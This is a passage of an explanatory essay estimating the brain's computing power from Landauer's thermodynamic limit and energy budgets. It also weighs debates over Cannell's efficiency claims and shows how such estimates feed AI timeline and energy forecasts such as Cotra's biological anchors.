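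According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, considers this little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. A computer can move some entropy into parts of itself that store no information, but if it keeps running, it eventually has to pass that entropy on to its surroundings. Open Philanthropy's endnotes to Carlsmith's report describe a 2012 experiment that tested the limit by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny particle. The heat given off approached kT ln 2 as the erasure became slower. Later groups confirmed the result more precisely and with a single atom.

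For the brain, at a body temperature of 310 kelvin, the calculation is short:

- kT: 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 = 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ J
- energy per bit: 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ × 0.693 = 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J
- erasures per second: 20 W ÷ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J = 7 × 10²¹

Riedel points out that the brain has to get rid of its entropy through the blood and skull, so the calculation should use their temperature, about 310 kelvin, even though the surrounding air is usually cooler. The 20-watt figure is generous because it includes the heat that cells lose while making ATP. The brain's 10 watts of ATP would allow about 3 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If spikes and synapses use 13% of that ATP, as in Lennie's budget for the cortex, they could erase about 4 × 10²⁰ bits per second. The full 20 watts are safer for an upper limit because they don't depend on an estimate of how the brain uses its energy.

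Sandberg gets a higher ceiling, 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second, because he takes the minimum to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Carlsmith noticed the difference but couldn't explain it. Sandberg probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, which is 0.693. Multiplying 4.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules by 0.301 gives 1.29 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which matches his figure. With the natural logarithm, his ceiling would also be 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

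Landauer's original formula covers the special case in which the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the surroundings have a single temperature. David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains the general version in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). In that version, the minimum energy is T multiplied by the drop in entropy. Resetting a memory cell that holds a 1 only 3% of the time, for example, takes about a fifth of kT ln 2. The limit of 7 × 10²¹ per second therefore applies to bits of information erased, and the brain could reset more memory cells than that if their contents were predictable.

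Wolpert accepts the calculation as a first pass, fit for a popular science magazine but not for a physics journal. The brain constantly takes in new information, runs many computations at once and has parts at different temperatures. He thinks accounting for all this properly would be a large research project.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but you can't recover 58 and 23 from 81 alone. An ordinary FLOP discards information in the same way. It turns two n-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least n bits unless the machine keeps a copy of an input. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling falls to about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 10²¹.

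Real circuits also erase the results of intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a 2011 analysis by Hänninen and colleagues in which the most efficient multiplier erased 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. Actual chips erase roughly one bit whenever a transistor switches, and an 8-bit digital multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors.

| What one operation erases | Bits | Ceiling at 20 W (FLOP/s) |
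|---|---|---|
| A single bit | 1 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| One of two 8-bit inputs | 8 | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Everything in an efficient 8-bit multiplier | 512 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| One bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Carlsmith gives little weight to the digital multipliers because an analogue circuit, which represents numbers as currents, can multiply with only four to eight transistors. He therefore uses 10²¹ as his main figure.

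These ceilings apply to a computer that does arithmetic in the usual way at body temperature. They also limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, but only if the brain doesn't do much more computation per erased bit than such a computer does.

### Computing without erasing

The laws of physics don't rule that out, because a computer can avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. For example, it can replace 58 and 23 with 58 and their sum, 81, instead of with 81 alone. Subtracting 58 from 81 then recovers the 23. Computer scientists call an operation logically reversible if its output determines its input. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for such an operation.

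However, the saved numbers pile up, and erasing them at the end would undo the benefit. In Charles Bennett's solution, the computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards, which returns all the saved numbers to their starting values without erasing anything. The computer can also work in short stretches, rewinding after each one, which takes less memory but more steps. Riedel says that converting a large computation in this way makes it two or three times slower at worst.

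The number of bits a computation has to erase is therefore a poor guide to how many operations it requires. The philosopher of physics David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of factoring a number that is the product of two primes. Only one pair of primes produces that number, so replacing it with its factors loses no information, and a computer could in principle do this without erasing any bits. But finding the factors of a large number can take an enormous number of operations.

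Wolpert doubts that reversible computing avoids the limit for a reusable machine. Before each new calculation, the machine has to clear the old input and intermediate results, and he thinks this cancels any savings. Riedel disagrees, because in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and the answer. Bennett's method clears the intermediate results without irreversibly erasing them, so only the input and the answer remain.

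They may partly be making different comparisons. In the published work that Carlsmith quotes in his endnotes, Wolpert compares a reversible circuit with an ideal device that turns the input into the output in a single step. He finds no clear way for the circuit to do better than the ideal device. But the ideal device would erase far fewer bits than an ordinary computer, which erases some at nearly every step.

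In the brain, the gap between these could be huge. An optic nerve has about a million axons. If each delivered 10 bits per second, a fully reversible brain would have to erase about 10⁷ bits of input from that eye each second. The ceiling allows almost 10¹⁵ times as many erasures per second.

### Why the ceiling probably holds anyway

Riedel and Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, both think it very unlikely that the brain does the equivalent of many FLOPs for each bit it erases. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons scatter off the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right, discarding nearly all the information. He adds that human-written software is full of irreversible steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan,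 January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan expects roughly one erasure per operation in computing systems generally, because they rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it.

These are good reasons to think that the brain erases a lot of bits, but the ceiling depends on how many it erases per useful operation. For the ceiling to hold, that number must average at least one, and one FLOP must be enough to replace the operation. A reversible machine could also reduce trillions of photons to a left-or-right choice, and it would have to erase only the input, no matter how many operations it used to decide.

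The comparison with software is also weak. Riedel himself notes that ordinary computers waste so much energy in other ways that programmers have had no reason to avoid erasures. Paul Christiano argued that if evolution had found useful reversible components, brains might have relied on them from the start. He imagined proteins that multiply matrices without losing information. Kaplan didn't think this was a helpful example of what the brain could be doing.

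Carlsmith finds the arguments from the brain's hardware stronger. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and neurons seem badly suited to that. Kaplan points out that they are large and warm, and that they boost their signals above background noise, which produces waste heat. Processes that rely on diffusion, such as the movement of transmitter across a synapse, always increase entropy. He says each neuron would need a very specialised component in a carefully controlled environment to compute reversibly, and that keeping it running for long would be hard.

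Engineers have not made reversible computing work on a useful scale either. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, said in 2014 that the necessary engineering would make the best devices of the time look as crude as "chiseling stone tablets".

Some biological machinery does work close to the limit. In a study he co-authored, Wolpert estimates that ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, use only about 100 times the minimum energy. So living cells can process information efficiently, but a ribosome adds one amino acid at a time to a chain it is holding, whereas a cortical neuron has to send each spike along 100 mm of axon.

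Neurons could also be doing efficient computing internally, where nobody has looked for it. Kaplan considers this implausible because neurons are fairly similar across species. If they did vast amounts of internal computing, the few neurons of very simple animals would too, and someone would have to explain how and when that ability evolved.

Carlsmith acknowledges that Landauer's limit is no longer an obvious unit if the ceiling rests on how much energy the brain's parts use. One ATP molecule is a more natural choice. It releases enough energy to erase about 27 bits at that limit, and the whole brain uses about 1.3 × 10²⁰ molecules per second. At one FLOP per ATP, the ceiling is about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would lower the ceiling to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

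Other experts were less convinced. In interviews quoted by Open Philanthropy, Stephen Larson thought the brain might compute in ways that don't require erasing information, and Wallace doubted that Landauer's principle could give an informative limit. Frank thought nearly reversible processes might play a part in cognition, though he leaned weakly towards the view that a digital model could leave them out.

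Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He relies partly on the physicists' confidence and partly on the lower estimates from other methods, including his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ from counting spikes and synapses. Since 10²¹ is 10,000 times the top of that range, it doesn't help narrow the range. Kaplan thinks the true figure is so far below the ceiling that using Landauer's principle is like using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election.

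The ceiling is more useful for judging very high estimates. In 2008 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain's electrical activity in detail would take 10²² FLOP/s, and that including its chemistry would take 10²⁵. Running Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron would take 2 × 10²¹. If the brain's tasks required that much arithmetic, the brain would have to be more efficient than an ideal 8-bit computer with the same power supply. More likely, such detailed models do a lot of arithmetic that the tasks don't need.

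### How far synapses are from the limit

In Lennie's budget, the receiving cell uses 1.4 × 10⁵ ATP molecules, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, for each packet of transmitter that a synapse releases. That much energy could erase 3.8 million bits at the Landauer limit. If the release conveys one bit, the synapse uses about 3.8 million times the minimum energy. If it conveys five bits, the synapse uses about 760,000 times the minimum. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times kT per bit, a range that includes both figures.

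Sandberg arrives at a much larger gap by estimating how much information the brain loses as it runs. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, so someone who knows the present state only roughly becomes less and less sure of what comes next. Each time the range of possible states doubles, they have lost one bit of information. A measure called the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy gives the rate of this loss. Monteforte and Wolf, whose work Sandberg cites, calculated it for a simple model of neurons and found a loss of roughly one bit per neuron for each spike. The rest of the estimate is arithmetic:

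- information lost: 10¹¹ neurons × 1 spike per second × 1 bit = 10¹¹ bits per second
- least power needed to erase it: 10¹¹ × 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ J = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W
- gap: 20 W ÷ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W = 7 × 10¹⁰, or about 11 orders of magnitude

(Sandberg's own minimum power is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts because of his lower energy per bit, but the gap is still about 11 orders of magnitude.)

The two gaps differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, but they are compatible. If a spike counts as one bit, the gap is the energy per spike divided by the Landauer limit, and Lennie's 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per spike gives 6 × 10¹⁰. A spike uses 17,000 times as much energy as the receiving cell uses for one release, because the spike triggers 8,750 releases and must also travel along the axon. Sandberg counts the spike as a single yes-or-no decision and leaves out what thousands of receiving cells do with it. Levy and Calvert's gap of 10⁸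 lies between the two mainly because they count only the energy they assign to computation, about 0.1 watts for the whole cortex. They also count about 7 bits per second for each neuron, which narrows their gap further.

Computers also use far more energy than the limit. In 2020 Carlsmith put their energy use at 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the minimum per bit erased, with progress expected to level off between 10³ and 10⁵ times the minimum. A FLOP involves many erasures, so its energy use is even further above the limit for one bit. The V100 graphics processor, running at 300 watts, uses 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, about a billion times that limit. If a transmitter release does the work of one FLOP, the synapse uses less than 1% of the energy the V100 uses per FLOP.

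Another of Sandberg's comparisons makes synapses look nearly as efficient as physics allows. He divides the brain's maximum number of erasures per second among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which gives every synapse 20 million erasures per second, or about 8 million with the corrected limit. Simulating a synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, so the synapse's power would cover only 17 erasures per FLOP by his figures and 7 by the corrected ones. Under the corrected limit, if each FLOP erased 8 bits, even an ideal computer would need more power to run the simulation than the real synapse uses. Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient computers, but this assumes that a synapse does useful work equal to all the arithmetic in its simulation, even in the long gaps between spikes.

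### Cannell's practical limit

Jacob Cannell thinks that gaps of a million or more are misleading, because no practical computer could work anywhere near kT ln 2. In an online essay, *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he assessed the brain's efficiency in energy, space, speed and learning, and concluded that it is close to the best a practical 10-watt computer could be. He later criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, for claiming that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky's figure is close to the four-million-fold gap for a transmitter release.

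In 2023 an admirer of Jake Cannell who felt unable to judge the physics offered money for a serious check of his technical claims, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. The debate that followed was mostly about reliability, analogue signals and wiring.

Cannell argues that a bit stored with only the Landauer energy is useless because thermal noise would flip it almost half the time. He calculates that 0.1 electronvolts (eV) lowers the error rate to about 1%, and that fast, reliable computing takes about 1 eV (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

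DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous critic, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a machine may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but doesn't have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle it can recover everything except kT ln 2. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all of it, and that recovering it belongs to the speculative field of reversible computing. DaemonicSigil is right about the physical limit, and Cannell's answer in effect concedes this. The 50-fold penalty applies to the machines people know how to build, but physics doesn't require it.

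The analogue argument makes a bigger difference. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, both represented by numbers of charged particles. Random variation in a count grows with its square root, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. At around 0.1 eV per particle, the total is close to Cannell's estimate of 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules, per multiplication. A real synaptic event uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, only 11 times as much.

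DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analogue. A digital one has to erase at most the two 8-bit inputs, which takes 16 × 0.02 eV, or 0.32 eV. By that standard, the synapse uses about 200,000 times the minimum.

Even for an analogue device, the result depends heavily on the assumed precision. At 4 bits, the synapse would need only 16², or 256, particles, and the minimum would fall by a factor of 256, leaving the real synapse about 3,000 times above it. Cannell himself says that artificial networks need about 8 bits to store a weight over the long term but can use 4 or fewer when passing signals. Real synapses are also very noisy, and a signal that fails to trigger a release half the time is far too imprecise to distinguish 256 levels.

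One participant in the prize discussion asked how the brain could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit when each signal involves thousands of transmitter molecules and ions, all moving irreversibly. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than a single logic gate, because it stores a weight, reads it, multiplies by it and updates it. The participant answered that this didn't explain why these operations should take so many particles. The counting argument would explain it, but only for a synapse that needs about 8 bits of precision in every signal.

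### Does moving a bit take energy?

In the dispute over wiring, Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies a bit to the next, losing energy each time. The model gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre, and about ten times that for highly reliable signals. At the higher figure, sending 10 bits per second along a billion metres of axons and dendrites takes about one watt, a tenth of the power the brain gets from ATP.

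DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepted that light or superconducting wires could carry signals with little loss, but thought both impractical for the short, dense connections that brains and chips need.

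In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Steven Byrnes, another critic, rejected the tiles altogether. Suppose the voltage at one end of a wire 100 micrometres long rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length. The wire never holds different bits at different points, so it has no bits to copy from tile to tile or erase.

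Another prize-winning entry tested the minimum on a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal goes in at one end, about 0.9 watts turn to heat on the way. With ordinary thermal noise, the standard formula for a channel's capacity allows about 160 billion bits per second to get through. The heat lost is therefore

0.9 W ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per bit per millimetre

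or 0.06 femtojoules, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. Nobody could wire a brain or a chip with cable that thick, so this doesn't show that small wires can do as well. But a single counterexample is enough to show that the minimum isn't a law of physics.

Some of the brain's own axons may also use less than Cannell's minimum of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Lennie's unmyelinated axon, with an overlap factor of 1.3, is well above it, at about 200 femtojoules per millimetre for each spike. But a spike takes only about 16 femtojoules to travel one millimetre along Merkle's myelinated axon, including the ATP for pumping out the sodium. If a spike carries 10 bits, which is Christiano's rough estimate, that is 1.6 femtojoules per bit. Any spike that carries more than about two bits would fall below the minimum. Cannell could propose a separate figure for axons, since salt water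 and metal conduct differently, but his one-watt estimate uses the same figure for both.

### The outcome of the prize

The contest drew more than 100 comments. The organiser awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and a commenter called spxtr, and funded the prizes with Cannell and Eli Tyre. Erdil, who had suggested testing the wiring claim on a real cable, won partly for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed. All four prizes were for new and substantial technical arguments, and under the rules the organiser would not judge who was right.

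However, the organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid, while still finding many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The organiser was a self-described layman, so the physical arguments matter more than the verdict.

Cannell also agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" after a commenter complained that "thermodynamic limits" suggested an impossibility he hadn't proved. With that change, his claim no longer contradicts the four-million-fold gap between a synapse and the Landauer limit. It becomes a prediction that engineers will find most of the gap too hard to close.

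## Using the estimates in forecasts of AI

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from estimates of the brain's computing power. Some use them to predict when companies will be able to afford a computer as capable as a person. Others multiply the estimates by the energy a computer uses per operation and conclude that such a machine would need an impossible amount of electricity.

The oldest forecasts compared computers directly with the brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. But a fast enough computer still needs the right software, as Moravec recognised. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational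 Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) gives for the brain, but nobody had software that would make it do everything a person can. The report gives a version of this objection for machine learning, where developers get the software by training it, which requires running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games.

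### From the brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method starts from the brain:

- brain: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- model: 10¹⁶ FLOPs per subjective second, on the assumption that human designs are less efficient than evolved ones
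- parameters (the model's adjustable weights): 10¹⁶ ÷ 30 = 3 × 10¹⁴

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. Cotra chose the factor of 30 because existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they run, and a model would have to run roughly 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep pace with a person. She based the range of 0.1 to 10 partly on firing rates. If parameters are like synapses, and each synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the model should use each parameter about that often. She got similar numbers from human reading speeds and reaction times.

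A larger model needs more training data. The amount of computation also depends on how long it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It might be a few minutes at most for handling customer service calls, but years for the ability to master complex new skills. Her formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOPs per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, her median is 10³¹ FLOP. That works out at about 3 × 10¹³ training episodes, or one for every ten parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP in all.

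Cotra also made estimates from the genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. She called these starting points anchors and combined them in a weighted average. The table gives her medians and the weights from a summary by the research group Epoch AI. The last column is based on how each anchor uses the brain estimate.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher figure for brain FLOP/s |
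|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 15% | About 100 times more training |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | About 100 times more |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 20% | About 100 times more |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10 times more |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 times more |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Almost none |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

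The lifetime anchor is the simplest. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machines need far more data than people do (GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read). She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP because companies could already have afforded training runs at the low end of the range and had not produced a transformative model. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, did not transform the world either, although Epoch AI notes that it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is more than twice the brain's 32-year total.

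### What a tenfold change in firing rate does

In the neural network anchors, if the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is ten times higher, each second of training takes ten times as much computation. The model is also ten times larger, so it needs nearly ten times as much data. Cotra therefore uses the rule of thumb that a tenfold change in the model's FLOP/s changes the training computation about a hundredfold.

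A tenfold change in the firing rate has a smaller effect than this, because about a third of Carlsmith's total is arithmetic for neurons' firing decisions, which stays the same however often the neurons fire. A tenfold lower firing rate cuts the total to 40% of what it was, and a tenfold higher one raises it sevenfold. By Cotra's rule, the training computation would then fall by a factor of about 6 or rise by a factor of about 50.

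Arguably, the firing rate should also be counted only once. If parameters stand for synapses, a lower firing rate reduces how often the brain uses each synapse, but not how many synapses it has. The model would need fewer FLOP/s but just as many parameters and as much data. Cotra doesn't make this adjustment, since she keeps the ratio of FLOP/s to parameters fixed.

Even a hundredfold change in the estimate has a limited effect on the forecast, because the computation available for training grows quickly. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and spending to double every two years after 2025. At these rates, effective computation grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about five years.

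The horizon length affects Cotra's forecast far more than the firing rate does. Her median estimate rises by a factor of ten million from the short horizon to the long one, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. So choosing between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, a major focus of work on the brain's energy budget, changes a forecast of this kind by a few years at most.

### How the forecast fared

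Cotra's median date for affordable transformative AI was about 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it up to 2040. Both dates now look late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to her forecast for algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. She had relied largely on a study of image recognition and had said that she researched this part of the forecast least. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Astral Codex Ten gives as her assumption. At the faster rate, a hundredfold change in the training requirement moves the forecast date by only about two years.

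In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. Its median was 2043, and a later recalculation with measured growth rates gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that the choice of anchor barely mattered, since keeping only the human-brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same dates as the full weighted average. This makes the forecast more robust, but it also means that a correct date would be very weak evidence that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

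Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later model, GATE, still base their training requirements on the brain. Other recent forecasts rely on evidence about AI that hardly existed in 2020, such as the length of the tasks models can finish, how much they speed up their developers' work and how much revenue they earn. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its median dates for AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. A tenfold change in brain FLOP/s would now cause a shift of roughly the same size.

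Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but defends it as a way to set bounds on AI timelines. This more modest use seems right for brain estimates that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. No new method had done so by the time of the 2026 retrospective, though he was right that 2050 was too late.

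### Krauss's 10 terawatts

In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that human-level machines were far off. He wrote that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That is about 40 doublings, which would take 120 years at three years per doubling.

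Krauss didn't say how many operations per second he assumed, so Sandberg worked backwards from the figure of 10 terawatts. The average computer of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation, which gives 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With the more efficient graphics processors of the day, at about 1 nanojoule per operation, the answer would be 10²². Sandberg pointed out that a single such processor could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech recognition uses only a small part of the brain, but surely more than the 10⁻¹¹ that these figures would imply.

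He mainly objected that assuming an operation count and then calculating its energy use "will give you any answer you want". The table supports this objection. Its last column uses the B200, a chip common in AI data centres in 2026, which Nvidia rates at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP.

| Assumed operations per second | Average computer, about 2015 (25 nJ) | Sandberg's graphics processor (1 nJ) | B200 at its rated speed |
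|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 250 kW | 10 kW | 4 W |
| 10¹⁵ | 25 MW | 1 MW | 440 W |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.5 GW | 100 MW | 44 kW |
| 4 × 10²⁰ | 10 TW | 400 GW | 180 MW |

The table doesn't measure how fast chips have improved, because the operations in its three columns aren't equivalent. The B200 gets its speed from the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use. But the comparison is fair to Krauss's argument, which was about the power a machine would need, not the power the average computer used. Even the number of operations implied by his own figure would now take 180 megawatts to perform, which a large data centre can supply.

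Another problem is that the 120 years are the time until a computer runs on as little power as a brain, which a human-level machine doesn't have to do. If it could use a gigawatt, Krauss's premises would require a 10,000-fold improvement, which is about 13 doublings, or 40 years. Sandberg also put the doubling time at 1.57 years instead of three, which would roughly halve both estimates.

### The "Erasi equation"

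Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, made a more explicit version of the argument. They proposed what they call the Erasi equation, short for Energy Requirement for Artificial Superintelligence:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the brain's power, estimated at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy-efficient brains are than computers. G is the number of human brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to surpass them.

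They took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times longer than in life. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so it would need 2.7 gigawatts at that slow speed. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient, then multiplied by 30,000 to correct for the speed, which gave 2.7 × 10¹³. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts actually gives 2.25 × 10⁸, so their f is four times too high. In an argument on this scale, the slip makes little difference.)

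For G they used all 8 billion people, and for s they used 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one:

12 W × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

This is about 2% of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single brain threefold would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A preprint of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, used a slowdown of 300,000 instead of 30,000 and required the AI to outperform 8 million people, its estimate of how much of humanity's effort goes into planning and coordination. The result was 7.8 × 10²² watts. The preprint's optimistic case also assumed that a simplified imitation of the brain could use a thousandth of the energy of a detailed simulation, which reduced the power needed for a single brain to 10¹³ watts.

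The weakest input is f, because it measures the computation needed to simulate a brain rather than to perform the brain's tasks. Scaled up to a human brain, the Blue Brain simulation would need 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s to run at full speed. That is about 400 times Carlsmith's Landauer-based ceiling of 10²¹, so most of the arithmetic probably goes into reproducing biology that the brain's tasks don't require.

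Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation, with no "shortcuts" through clever programming. They compare intelligence to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it. But a car and an ox use different fuel to do that work, and nobody has shown that a mental task requires a fixed number of operations in the way that moving a cart requires a fixed amount of work. Their conclusion follows from their assumption that human-level intelligence has no shortcut like the one a computer takes in Sandberg's example of sorting a list.

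The equation does point to a real limit on how many human-level systems can run at once, although energy would not prevent anyone from building one. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a B200 could do so using 440 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre could run about 2 million such systems. Running three for each of the world's 8 billion people would take about 10 terawatts, nearly nine times the generating capacity of the United States.

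Energy could also limit training much more severely than running. On B200s at their rated speed, a model of the size Cotra expected would need 4.4 kilowatts to run at human pace. Training it with 10³¹ FLOP, her median for a short horizon, would take a one-gigawatt data centre 140 years. Training it with her medium-horizon estimate would take 3,000 times longer. These figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and better ones have since greatly reduced the computation needed. But a serious argument from energy would have to be about training, and neither Krauss nor Stiefel and Coggan calculated how much energy training would take.

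### A current model beside the brain

Since 2020 it has become possible to check some of this against machines that do a good deal of human work. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a convenient example because its weights are public. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so at a typical output speed of 50 tokens per second the calculation is:

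- FLOPs per token: 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁰
- FLOP/s: 6.4 × 10¹⁰ × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹²
- power on a B200 at its rated speed: 3.2 × 10¹² × 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ J = 1.4 W

The model therefore runs on about a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range, and about a three-hundredth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough. It also writes much faster than a person. At 5 tokens per second, close to human reading speed, it would need 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about 30,000 times less than Cotra expected of a transformative model. (Long documents add some arithmetic that this simple rule leaves out.)

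The 1.4-watt figure is too low, because it assumes that the chip runs at its rated speed. A chip that is writing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If it reaches only a tenth of its rated speed, the figure rises to 14 watts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The model is also too big for one chip. A machine with eight B200s can draw more than 8 kilowatts, hundreds of times the power of a brain, and the power per user is low only because many people share the machine. Whether the model uses more or less power per user than a brain therefore depends on how busy the machine is.

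Energy per operation doesn't determine whether the model or the brain uses less energy on a task, because they do such different numbers of operations. At its rated speed, the chip uses about 40 times as much energy per FLOP as the cortex uses per synaptic event, by Lennie's figures. But the energy a 14-watt brain uses in an eight-hour working day would be enough for the model to write about 2 million tokens. A short report takes a few thousand tokens, so the model uses far less energy on it than the brain of a person who spends the day writing it. A long programming job, in which the model rereads its files and tries again many times, can take more than 2 million.

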